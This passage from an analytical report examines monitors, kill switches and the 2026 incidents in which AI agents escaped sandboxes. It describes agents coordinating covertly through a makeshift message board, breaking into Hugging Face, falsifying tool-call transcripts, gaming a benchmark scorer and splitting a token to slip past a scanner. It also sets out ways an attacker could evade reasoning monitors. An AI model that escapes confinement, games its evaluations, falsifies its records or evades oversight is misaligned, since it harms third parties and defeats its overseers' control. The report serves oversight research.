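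But the user has a reason to click "continue", since they want the task finished. They may also not recognise an attack, particularly if each step looks harmless on its own. A company could let users dismiss ordinary alarms and send those about credentials or sandbox escapes to security staff.

OpenAI calls the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. The company hasn't published how often the monitor paused a session or how many of those pauses users overruled, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

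### What the developers' own tests measured

OpenAI tested the July monitor by rerunning the model with the new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

One weakness of this test is that the model doesn't necessarily repeat the same action. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the model's output is partly random and that the company could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. If ten replays produce only three new attempts at misconduct and the monitor catches all three, it could still miss up to 63% of such attempts, at 95% confidence.

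The severity of the missed actions is also debatable. In one, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored its owner's machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. Both did little damage, partly through luck. An operator that wants to know what the monitor would miss next time should grade an action by the damage it could have done.

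For its October update, OpenAI instead replayed the recorded behaviour from the July breakout. Diario TI reports that the current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, and that OpenAI has published no independent validation. With a recording, testers don't depend on the agents misbehaving again, but they can't see how the agents would have reacted to being stopped. Detection is also to be expected if developers improved the detector after studying the same incident.

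Neither replay measures false alarms, because both concentrate on runs with known misconduct. Judging by its section titles, OpenAI's October post also covers audits of current internal traffic, which could provide that measurement if OpenAI published how many healthy runs the monitor flagged.

#### Anthropic's simulated attacks

Anthropic has released figures that allow a rough estimate of its monitor's true-positive rate. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 described automated monitoring for sabotage and other misbehaviour. The monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up risky actions and alert people. Anthropic tested it on 40 specially designed attacks, with ten monitoring trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught eight every time.

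The company's summary was that it caught 50% of malicious behaviour. This counts an attack as caught even if the monitor noticed it in only one of ten trials. The remaining 12 attacks were caught between one and nine times each, so the average rate per trial was somewhere between 23% and 47%:

lowest rate = (8 × 10 + 12 × 1) / 400 = 23%

highest rate = (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) / 400 = 47%

The rate per trial matters in daily operation because a monitor usually checks each action once. Checking everything ten times could raise the rate to 50%, but would also multiply the cost. If each check had an independent false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten checks would flag about 1% of healthy runs.

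Running the monitor again wouldn't help with the 20 attacks it never caught. Anthropic specially designed the attacks, so they may be harder to catch than those the monitor usually faces, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to all misconduct. The percentages also don't measure false alarms.

Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which are now patched. This resembles the adaptive testing by outsiders that security researchers recommend, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't give a detection rate.

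OpenAI says it tests its defenses with teams of its strongest models, which continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but models capable of breaking out of a sandbox may have changed that. Human attackers remain useful because a model that knows how to escape might not reveal it in a test.

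### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced a central service meant to give monitors a dependable way to stop what they detect. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the service tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A research job might be a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. The code that runs it is separate from the inference engine, which runs the model on graphics processors. One job can use several engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the sequence:

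1. The job registers with Control Room and names its approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room gives the job an identifier.
3. The job includes this identifier whenever it asks an engine for model output.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and produces the output only if it does.
5. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engines refuse the job's further requests.

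OpenAI put the stop button in its inference code rather than in each job's code. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports the company's explanation that job code is a poor place for critical protections because many different researchers write it and frequently change it. The inference code has far fewer versions, and every request has to pass through it, so the stop works even if a job's own code is faulty.

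The same design means that Control Room stops a whole job rather than one instance. A training job may run many agents, and all of them lose access to the model when one causes a stop. That makes sense if they share the cause of the problem, as agents with the same weights and task may well do. But if a job runs 1,000 healthy agents, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a monitor that stops the job on every alarm has a 63% chance of stopping it unnecessarily.

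#### When the switch itself fails

Control Room is fail-closed. If a fault or a malicious actor disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to its remaining research within days. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without Control Room, whether by accident or on purpose.

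A single fault could therefore halt much of OpenAI's research. That is easier to accept than halting a service that customers depend on. Control Room doesn't cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers. OpenAI says these are already more centralised and that its staff can take models down quickly, but Diario TI points out that it doesn't say how long this takes.

### The slowest path from suspicion to stop

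The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Someone or something has to notice the problem and decide to intervene first. Adding the limits from OpenAI's posts gives the slowest path that its published targets allow:

| Stage | Longest time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the monitor's suspicion to an alert | 30 minutes | Target from August |
| From the alert to a decision to pause | 30 minutes | Limit that staff should observe |
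| From the order to the end of model output | 35 seconds | Stated maximum |
| Total | 1 hour 35 seconds | |

This estimate assumes that the August limits still apply, and it counts from the suspicion, not from the compromise. If the reviewing model checks an agent every 30 minutes, another half-hour may pass before any suspicion arises, for a total of just over an hour and a half.

An agent that takes one action every five seconds would complete about 720 actions in the first hour and seven more in the last 35 seconds. The delay in Control Room comes from a cache, which stores permissions so that the service can handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. On this path, doing so would shorten the total time by only 1%, while halving the time for human review would shorten it by a quarter.

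The cache matters more when the monitor sends the stop order without human involvement, as it can in severe cases, because 35 seconds may then be a large part of the total delay. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how long the order takes to reach Control Room after detection.

Handling a real incident can take longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for review. When an agent in a September training run got around its network restrictions, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the expected automatic stop failed, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room could have carried out a stop order quickly, but staff would still have been unsure whether to give one.

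A timer could help with that. If nobody had dismissed the alarm within 30 minutes, the software could have sent the stop order automatically, about two hours before the staff did.

#### What revocation leaves running

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that stopping a job ends only its access to the model. The job's code keeps running and may continue to request model output. If an agent has already written a script that copies files to another machine, the script can finish copying them because it needs no further model output.

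When a measure stops only model output, the operator still has to end the job's processes and revoke its credentials. The operator also has to check the files the job changed, because other jobs may follow instructions it left there.

The job could also get model output from another source. The September agent had reached an outside chatbot, which Control Room cannot switch off. OpenAI has decided to train frontier models without live internet access, which blocks this route as long as the network barrier holds.

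CIOL also points out that OpenAI has not published independent performance tests of Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were caused by false alerts. The 35 seconds is therefore the switch's intended speed and does not show how often OpenAI has used it correctly.

### Who triggers isolation in company products

Companies that buy or build agents must also decide whether to rely on software or people to isolate an agent. AWS recommends automatic isolation within minutes, with a way for staff to override it. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, relies on human review for its "Agent Kill Switch", which Axios describes as targeting the resources that agents need to run. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives an administrator control of its switch.

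Google's approach concerns an earlier stage. Like OpenAI, Google analyses anomalies in layers. This may improve the evidence behind an alarm, but it doesn't by itself determine who should act on it.

The designs differ most when nobody responds to an alarm, for example on a Sunday night:

| Design | Who triggers isolation | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| AWS guidance | Software | The agent is already isolated |
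| OpenAI's trajectory monitor | Software, which pauses the session | The session waits for the user |
| OpenAI's staged monitoring | Staff, or the monitor in severe cases | The activity continues unless the monitor orders a stop |
| MuleSoft | A person, after review | The agent continues |
| CrowdStrike | An administrator | The agent continues |

How often a manual switch stops healthy agents depends on the alarms that reach the administrator and on the administrator's judgement, so the switch has no false-positive rate of its own. A buyer comparing these products would need error rates for the alarms, the administrator and the switch working together.

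Vendors' claims about speed need the same care. "Within minutes" in AWS's guidance is a goal the customer has to meet, and OpenAI's 35-second figure excludes the time spent on detection and review. A useful test would plant a compromise at an unannounced time and measure the time until the agent can no longer do harm.

### Automatic or human-triggered isolation

Suppose the retailer's monitor raises an alarm that takes a person T minutes to review. The retailer can isolate the agent immediately and restore it if the alarm proves false, or leave it running until the reviewer decides. For simplicity, assume the reviewer always decides correctly.

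A compromised agent does harm worth r dollars per minute while it waits for review. Isolating a healthy agent costs a fixed amount F for the interruption, plus i dollars for each minute it sits idle. If p is the probability of compromise, isolating first is cheaper when

p > (F + i × T) / (F + i × T + r × T)

With an interruption cost of $15, an idle cost of $1 per minute and harm of $5 per minute, the threshold depends on the length of the review:

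| Time until a person decides | Isolate first if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 23% |
| 2.5 hours | 18% |

Slow reviews favour automatic isolation only up to a point, because a longer review gives a compromised agent more time to do harm but also keeps a wrongly isolated agent idle for longer. With these costs, an alarm needs a precision of at least about 17% to justify isolating first, however long the review takes, so an alarm with a precision of 4% would not qualify.

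The result changes if the agent can move money. At $500 of harm per minute, the threshold is 1.7% for a two-minute review and 0.3% for a 30-minute one. Even alarms that are usually false would then justify immediate isolation.

The main reason to isolate agents automatically is this speed. Agents work through the night and can take hundreds of actions while a person reads the alert. Software also applies the same rule each time, without the confusion that prolonged the September incident. If it isolates the agent before anyone investigates, the reviewer doesn't have to decide under pressure.

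People decide better than an automatic system when the decision depends on information the monitor doesn't have. If a recall triggers a hundred alarms, the manager who announced it can dismiss them all at once, while an automatic system might isolate a hundred agents. Human review also makes it harder for an attacker to disable a fleet by provoking false alarms, though the attacker can still try to overwhelm the reviewers.

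A company can apply different rules to different actions after an alarm. Its software could immediately hold any payment or outgoing message but let the agent continue to read and plan while a person decides whether to isolate it fully. This limits the damage during the review and disrupts less work than a complete stop, but it requires a correct list of the actions that can do harm. Reading a stranger's record belongs on that list if the agent can pass the contents to another agent.

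### The guide by three US agencies

Three US agencies issued the October 2026 guidance together: NIST, which develops technical standards, CISA, which helps protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency. Their guide deals with "control incidents", in which an agent departs from its operator's limits without an outsider causing it. The definition excludes prompt injection, so it would not cover the retailer's agent with the poisoned attachment, even though that agent might act exactly like one that opened the records uninstructed.

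According to the National Law Review's summary, the guide combines automatic shutdown of the affected trajectories with a pause for similar agents while people investigate. Its approach to the agent that set off the alarm is close to AWS's position, but it leaves people to decide what happens to the similar agents.

#### Monitors and canaries

The guide recommends canaries as well as monitors. In computer security, a canary is usually a decoy, such as a fake password or customer record, that no legitimate task requires. An alarm goes off when anyone uses it.

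Canaries can avoid much of the base-rate problem. Suppose that a compromised agent touches a canary in 20% of runs and a healthy agent does so in one in 100,000. A compromised agent is then 20,000 times as likely to trigger an alarm in a given run. At the base rate in Anthropic's evaluation runs, one in 23,500, about 46% of alarms would be correct, compared with only 4% for the monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

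The same canary would miss 80% of compromised runs, so it can't replace the monitor. It also works only if neither the agent nor the attacker can tell which record is false. A healthy agent that backs up the entire customer database will read the false record and set off a false alarm. To prevent this, the retailer would have to exempt the backup agent or choose a decoy, such as a false password, that raises an alarm only if someone tries to use it.

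#### Restarting after a control incident

The guide says that before a restart, operators should verify the model and its software, check the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident. OpenAI's experience suggests doing the last check in two ways. Operators can replay the recorded trajectory to test whether the monitor detects the known misconduct, and run the agent again several times to test the controls on behaviour that may differ from the recording.

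Both tests should include healthy runs, because a monitor that stopped every agent would otherwise pass.

#### Classifying an incident too early

Separating control incidents from attacks is useful because the two need different fixes. Separate counts could also show whether models are becoming more reliable, which a combined total would obscure.

The objection is that nobody may know the cause when the alarm sounds. The incident involving the retailer's four customer records could have been caused by a hidden instruction, a planted memory or the model's own choice, and the model's written reasoning may leave out the cause.

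Some cases remain ambiguous even after investigation. In one that OpenAI describes, staff told the long-running model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around its sandbox to do so. As in a prompt injection, it obeyed outside text against its operator's wishes, but nobody had hidden the text or meant any harm.

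The retailer can contain the agent without classifying the incident. Until investigators know the cause, they could record it as "cause unknown". If four of ten incidents were clearly attacks, two were clearly control incidents and the other four had unknown causes, the true number of control incidents would be between two and six. Reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading.

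## Incidents of 2026: what was detected, when and by whom

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published accounts, so readers can follow this failure of detection almost hour by hour.

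It helps to distinguish three delays in such cases, though reports often give only one. The time to detect runs from the start of the misconduct to the first alarm. The time to stop runs from the alarm until the agents can do no more harm. The time to notify runs from the alarm until the affected party learns of the misconduct.

### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to the spring. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed internet access for its task but had none. It tried to break into a shared service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file there. Four days later another agent used the same service to ask other agents for a file it was missing. More agents found these notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

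In late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Agents in this evaluation took over the package service on 26 June, and their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

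At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Within two days they had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

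### The signals OpenAI had

OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something on four occasions:

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
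| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was clearly one that OpenAI failed to act on. The tool had worked, and the responders had identified the right evaluation and the message board.

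According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered when they repaired the package service on 5 and 6 July. They removed the shared credentials and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. But the research model had been trained while the earlier message board was available, and its agents soon built another. Agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service after it had been online for 47 hours.

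Some of the risk was predictable before the agents started. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. They were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An operator short of computing power could monitor runs on unsolved tasks first.

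OpenAI claims that its current monitor of the models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is consistent with the replay in which the monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the first escape. But OpenAI built up this monitoring after studying the incident. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received the alarm let the run continue.

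### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own anomaly detection caught the intrusion. A language model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security records, and a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face could detect the attack without knowing who was behind it or which model the agents ran on, because it was watching what happened to its own systems.

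noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of attacker actions that the company reconstructed for each day:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

About two thirds of the actions took place on the weekend. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on Monday, about two days after the agents first obtained its data. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that some of the delay came after a signal was raised but before it reached a person, as happened at OpenAI.

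Most actions in the first two days were preparation that Hugging Face could hardly have noticed at the time. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it reconstructed the campaign from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox and matched them with its own platform records. Investigators therefore recovered the count of 17,600 actions afterwards, and a monitor at Hugging Face would have had much less data.

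Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. An operator who plans to use AI to review alarms should test beforehand whether the model will process logs that contain attack commands.

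### Why inspecting one agent at a time was not enough

OpenAI had already seen a smaller version of this problem when a long-running model split up an access token to get past a scanner. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment after such incidents, and observed that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. In July, the steps were spread across hundreds of agents.

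One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where others found and used them. One agent established that a technique would work but didn't use it, and soon afterwards an agent did. In another run, an agent read files already taken from Hugging Face but didn't access the servers they came from. Someone who read only one of these transcripts would have seen only part of the attack.

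The fragment could still have been alarming. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, and that they often wrote openly about cheating. A monitor reading one transcript at a time could have caught many of these agents if it had been running, but it would have had more trouble recognising that they were part of the same attack.

The 70,000 messages and files come to about 58 per agent over five days, in transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long, so a limit on messages per agent might not have been reached. A count across the whole service would have stood out almost at once, because the expected number of messages between agents that have no permission to communicate is zero. Within a few hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had joined and had sent over a thousand messages.

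The part of the package service that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages or files. After a first inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimated that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use. A baseline of normal activity for the whole service, rather than for each agent, might have revealed the unusual use without anyone reading the agents' reasoning.

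Pooling also works for weaker evidence. Suppose that each agent's behaviour adds only 0.05 nats of evidence for unauthorised coordination. With the alarm height of 11.5 used earlier, no single agent would come anywhere near an alarm. The sum over 230 agents would reach it:

230 × 0.05 = 11.5

This assumes that when no agent is compromised, the agents behave oddly independently of one another. A faulty software update can violate that assumption by making every agent behave strangely at once, so a pooled monitor needs information about such updates to avoid raising a false alarm for the whole fleet.

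#### Would isolating the leaders have helped?

One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, but these were only about 10% of all those given while it was active. Of 30 agents that the researchers sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other coordinators became more important as the attack on Hugging Face grew. Isolating this one alone would have left many agents with other sources of instructions.

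Removing many agents at once may have had more effect. Early on 12 July, many runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators the researchers had identified. The researchers couldn't determine why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly. But the agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed to the drop.

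#### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents had falsified tool calls, so the record didn't match what had happened. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases, because successful falsification would be hard to see in the transcript.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The statement appears in a passage about behaviour during training, so it may refer to different runs. It is safer for operators to plan for the outside finding, which supports checking transcripts against the logs of the systems that agents act on.

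### When does the clock start?

For the July case alone, the time to detect can be anything from eight days to three months, depending on which event counts as the beginning:

| Starting point | Days until the alarm of 19 July |
|---|---|
| First known file that agents wrote to the package service, 20 April | 90 |
| First known attempt to break into the service, 8 May | 72 |
| First use of the service to reach the internet, 26 May | 54 |
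| Takeover of the service, 26 June | 23 |
| Return to the internet after the rebuild, 8 July | 11 |
| First data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 8 |

The alarm that led OpenAI to stop the runs came 72 days after the first attempted break-in. The attack on Hugging Face began only on 11 July, so 72 days is not how long that attack went unnoticed. There were also three earlier signals during the 72 days, so OpenAI did not go the whole period without noticing anything.

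Even the figure of eight days makes detection look better than it was, because the alarm of 19 July concerned new activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. That alarm sounded only because the agents also acted against OpenAI's systems.

#### Five and a half hours to the first stop

The tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By 14:43, the agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They gained control of a host machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, one of them solved its assigned task.

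Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems on that day therefore came after detection. A faster detector would not have prevented that damage if the response had taken just as long. In its August summary, OpenAI called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

The shutdown also happened in stages. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and blocked the evaluation entirely. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the research model's family. It found one more version with little traffic and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. "Time to stop" could mean any of these dates, so a report should specify whether it means stopping the first run or the last copy.

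On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent therefore isn't enough if other agents can still read what it has stored.

#### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, having already reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in its internal investigation and was told that they had already been revoked because an attacker had used them.

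Details that appeared in both investigations, including the credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account, revealed the connection. The public disclosure alone had not. A victim could publish or share such details when it reports an attack, so that a company that suspects its own agents can immediately search its logs for them.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day and a half of its alarm, nine days after the breach. It publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. During those five days, the public knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but not whose agent it was.

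### The September training run

The September incident, in which the automatic stop failed, began much like the one in May, with an agent in a training run getting around its network restrictions. This time OpenAI had a monitor on the run, and the company says the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes.

Side by side, the cases look like this:

| Case | First noticed by | Time to detect | Time to stop | Time to notify |
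|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the package service | OpenAI's security tool | About a day at most | 8 days, until the service went offline | 9 days, to the service's vendor |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from its own side | Its anomaly detection | About 2 days | Probably less than a day | 3 days, to the public |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | OpenAI's security tool | 8 days | 5.5 hours to the first stop, 10 days to the last | 1 to 1.5 days, to Hugging Face |
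| September training run | OpenAI's misalignment monitor | Up to 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours | 5 days, to the public |

Between the July and September incidents, OpenAI's time to detect fell by a factor of about 800, while its time to the first stop only halved. In September, detection took about a tenth of the time from the escape to the stop, so an even faster monitor would have made little difference. Two incidents don't establish a trend, and the second involved much less activity, but they show why OpenAI went on to build Control Room, its central stop switch.

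The first row shows why a monitor shouldn't be judged by its speed alone. The security tool detected the takeover within about a day, faster than either company detected the attack on Hugging Face, but eight days passed before anyone acted against the takeover.

### Incidents that came to light in tests

Anthropic found its incidents by searching saved transcripts. It disclosed the first three on 30 July, between three and four months after the earliest of them, which occurred during an evaluation in April. Anthropic therefore took less than four months to detect that incident.

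Time to stop, in the usual sense, can't be measured for a search of old transcripts, because the runs they record can no longer be interrupted. The search can still reveal who needs to be told and what has to be repaired. It can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did with the fourth.

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, rather than the developer, noticed the misconduct in the institute's tests. OpenAI reports that the institute attributed two unsanctioned actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that an agent from another AI company had left in public. Neither company's logs would have contained a full record of the incident, the same problem as with the message board, but between companies. The institute said one possible cause was that it had not told the agents how they could use the open internet.

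### What case reports leave out

The companies involved decide what becomes public. OpenAI defined the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their text. The period began on 26 June, after the signal of 26 May. The takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July also fell outside it. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, but not on the question of whether the safeguards had worked. The researchers acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about the wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

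The researchers also had to leave much of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not state explicitly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the summaries of motives, because the researchers could check the counts against the data in several ways.

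Incidents that nobody has found are missing from every table, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose half of all incidents are discovered after one day and the other half after 200 days. A list of known cases compiled 100 days after they all began would include only the first half and show an average delay of one day. The list of 2026 incidents has the same bias, since a compromise that began in August and takes four months to discover can't be on it yet.

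The published cases appear to be a small selection. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies, and it wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Such logs would at least let researchers compare the well-known cases with ordinary ones.

The reports also do not record the alarms that staff rightly dismissed, or the healthy runs that set off no alarm. This makes the decision of 27 June hard to judge fairly. Agents in a hacking exercise probably scan networks often, and most such alerts may be harmless. The staff's advice looks reasonable if they had correctly let 200 similar runs continue, but careless if this was one of three such alerts. OpenAI gives no such count, and without one nobody can calculate the precision of its alarms or say how many evaluations a stricter rule would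 have interrupted.

Most of these agents also ran with fewer safeguards than commercial products. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Although this is the company's own result and covers only one benchmark, it is a good reason not to assume that a retailer's customer-service agent would cause incidents as often as the agents in tests did.

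#### Uninstructed agents and hijacked ones

Nearly all these cases involved no attacker. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were hiding from people, and the agents were often frank in their written reasoning. OpenAI's claim that a monitor of this reasoning would have caught them may therefore not hold for an instance that an attacker controls. An attacker who knows about the monitor can word the instructions so that the agent's reasoning sounds innocent, or have the agent work slowly enough to stay below every threshold.

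The message board is a partial exception because many agents joined the attack after reading requests from other agents, which they may have taken as instructions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The effect resembled a prompt injection spreading from agent to agent, although no person wrote the requests.

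Hugging Face's detection is the evidence that applies best to hijacked agents. Its monitor had no access to the agents' reasoning and relied on what they did to Hugging Face's systems. The agents would have left much the same traces if a criminal had sent them.

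## What wrongly isolating a healthy instance costs

Stopping agents at the first alarm would have prevented some of the harm in the 2026 incidents, but it would also have stopped more healthy agents. The rule for deciding when to isolate an instance represents the cost of such a mistake by a single number, c. An operator who wants to estimate c has to add up several costs:

| Cost | How to measure it |
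|---|---|
| Interrupted work | Harmless tasks completed with and without the safeguard |
| Lost state | Minutes or tokens needed to repeat the lost work |
| Half-finished transactions | Records left inconsistent, and the time to repair them |
| Failures in dependent services | Requests that fail or arrive late elsewhere |
| Analysts' time | Number of alarms × minutes per review |
| Avoidance by users | Safeguards switched off, and work moved to unmonitored agents |

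Avoidance is the hardest to measure, because people who get around a safeguard have a reason to hide it. The table leaves out the computing power used for monitoring, which the operator needs even if there are no alarms.

### Interrupted work

Researchers usually measure interrupted work by giving an agent harmless tasks with and without a safeguard. *Kairos* (2026) and *NOMOS* (2026) each present a safeguard that restricts what an agent can do through its tools. *CT0* (2026) tests two guards, S1 and S2, in a similar role. The table shows how each safeguard changed the results:

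| Safeguard | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, banking and other tasks | 83% → 85% | 47% → 3% |
| Kairos, open-ended tasks | 53% → 52% | 38% → 2% |
| CT0, guard S1 | 72% → 41% | 25% → 6% |
| CT0, guard S2 | 72% → 69% | 25% → 3% |
| NOMOS | 79% → 71% | 47% → 0% |
| Tool filtering, tested in NOMOS | 79% → 58% | 47% → 12% |

The papers used different agents and tasks, so the table doesn't rank their safeguards against each other. The samples are also small, with 32 harmless tasks for CT0 and 48 runs per safeguard for NOMOS. But the two CT0 guards faced the same test, and the agent completed ten fewer tasks with S1 than with no guard, and one fewer with S2. An operator who looked only at the attack figures would have missed most of the difference between the guards. Tool filtering caused large losses because it chooses the agent's tools once per task, and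 it removed some that the harmless tasks needed.

Tests without attacks can miss some of the harm of wrongly isolating healthy instances. On open-ended tasks, Kairos made almost no difference to task completion when there was no attack, but under attack, agents completed 37% of their users' tasks with it and 56% without it. Some of the agents it held up may have been ignoring the attack.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) examines what happens after a guard wrongly blocks an agent's call. One guard, PG-Checklist, blocked at least one call in 24.7% of harmless test episodes. In about a third of those, it never approved a call that the agent was allowed to make, and 100 of these 101 episodes failed. Another guard, Tool-Guard, intervened in only 2.6% of harmless episodes and never permanently blocked an authorised call. These guards block single calls, whereas isolating the whole instance blocks all of them,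 so the task can't finish until someone restores or replaces the agent.

A safeguard that requires human approval takes up someone's time, even if it doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, 2026) measures the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without that approval while remaining secure. If an agent takes 200 consequential actions a day, raising that share from 70% to 90% saves staff 40 approvals a day.

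### An agent stopped halfway through a migration

Suppose the retailer has an agent move 600,000 customer accounts to a new database, in batches of 1,000 that take a minute each. The agent copies a batch, checks the copies and deletes the originals. Customers can't place orders during the move, so every minute of delay costs the retailer $20. The agent has deleted 400 of the originals in batch 301 when a false alarm goes off. A reviewer needs 30 minutes to dismiss it.

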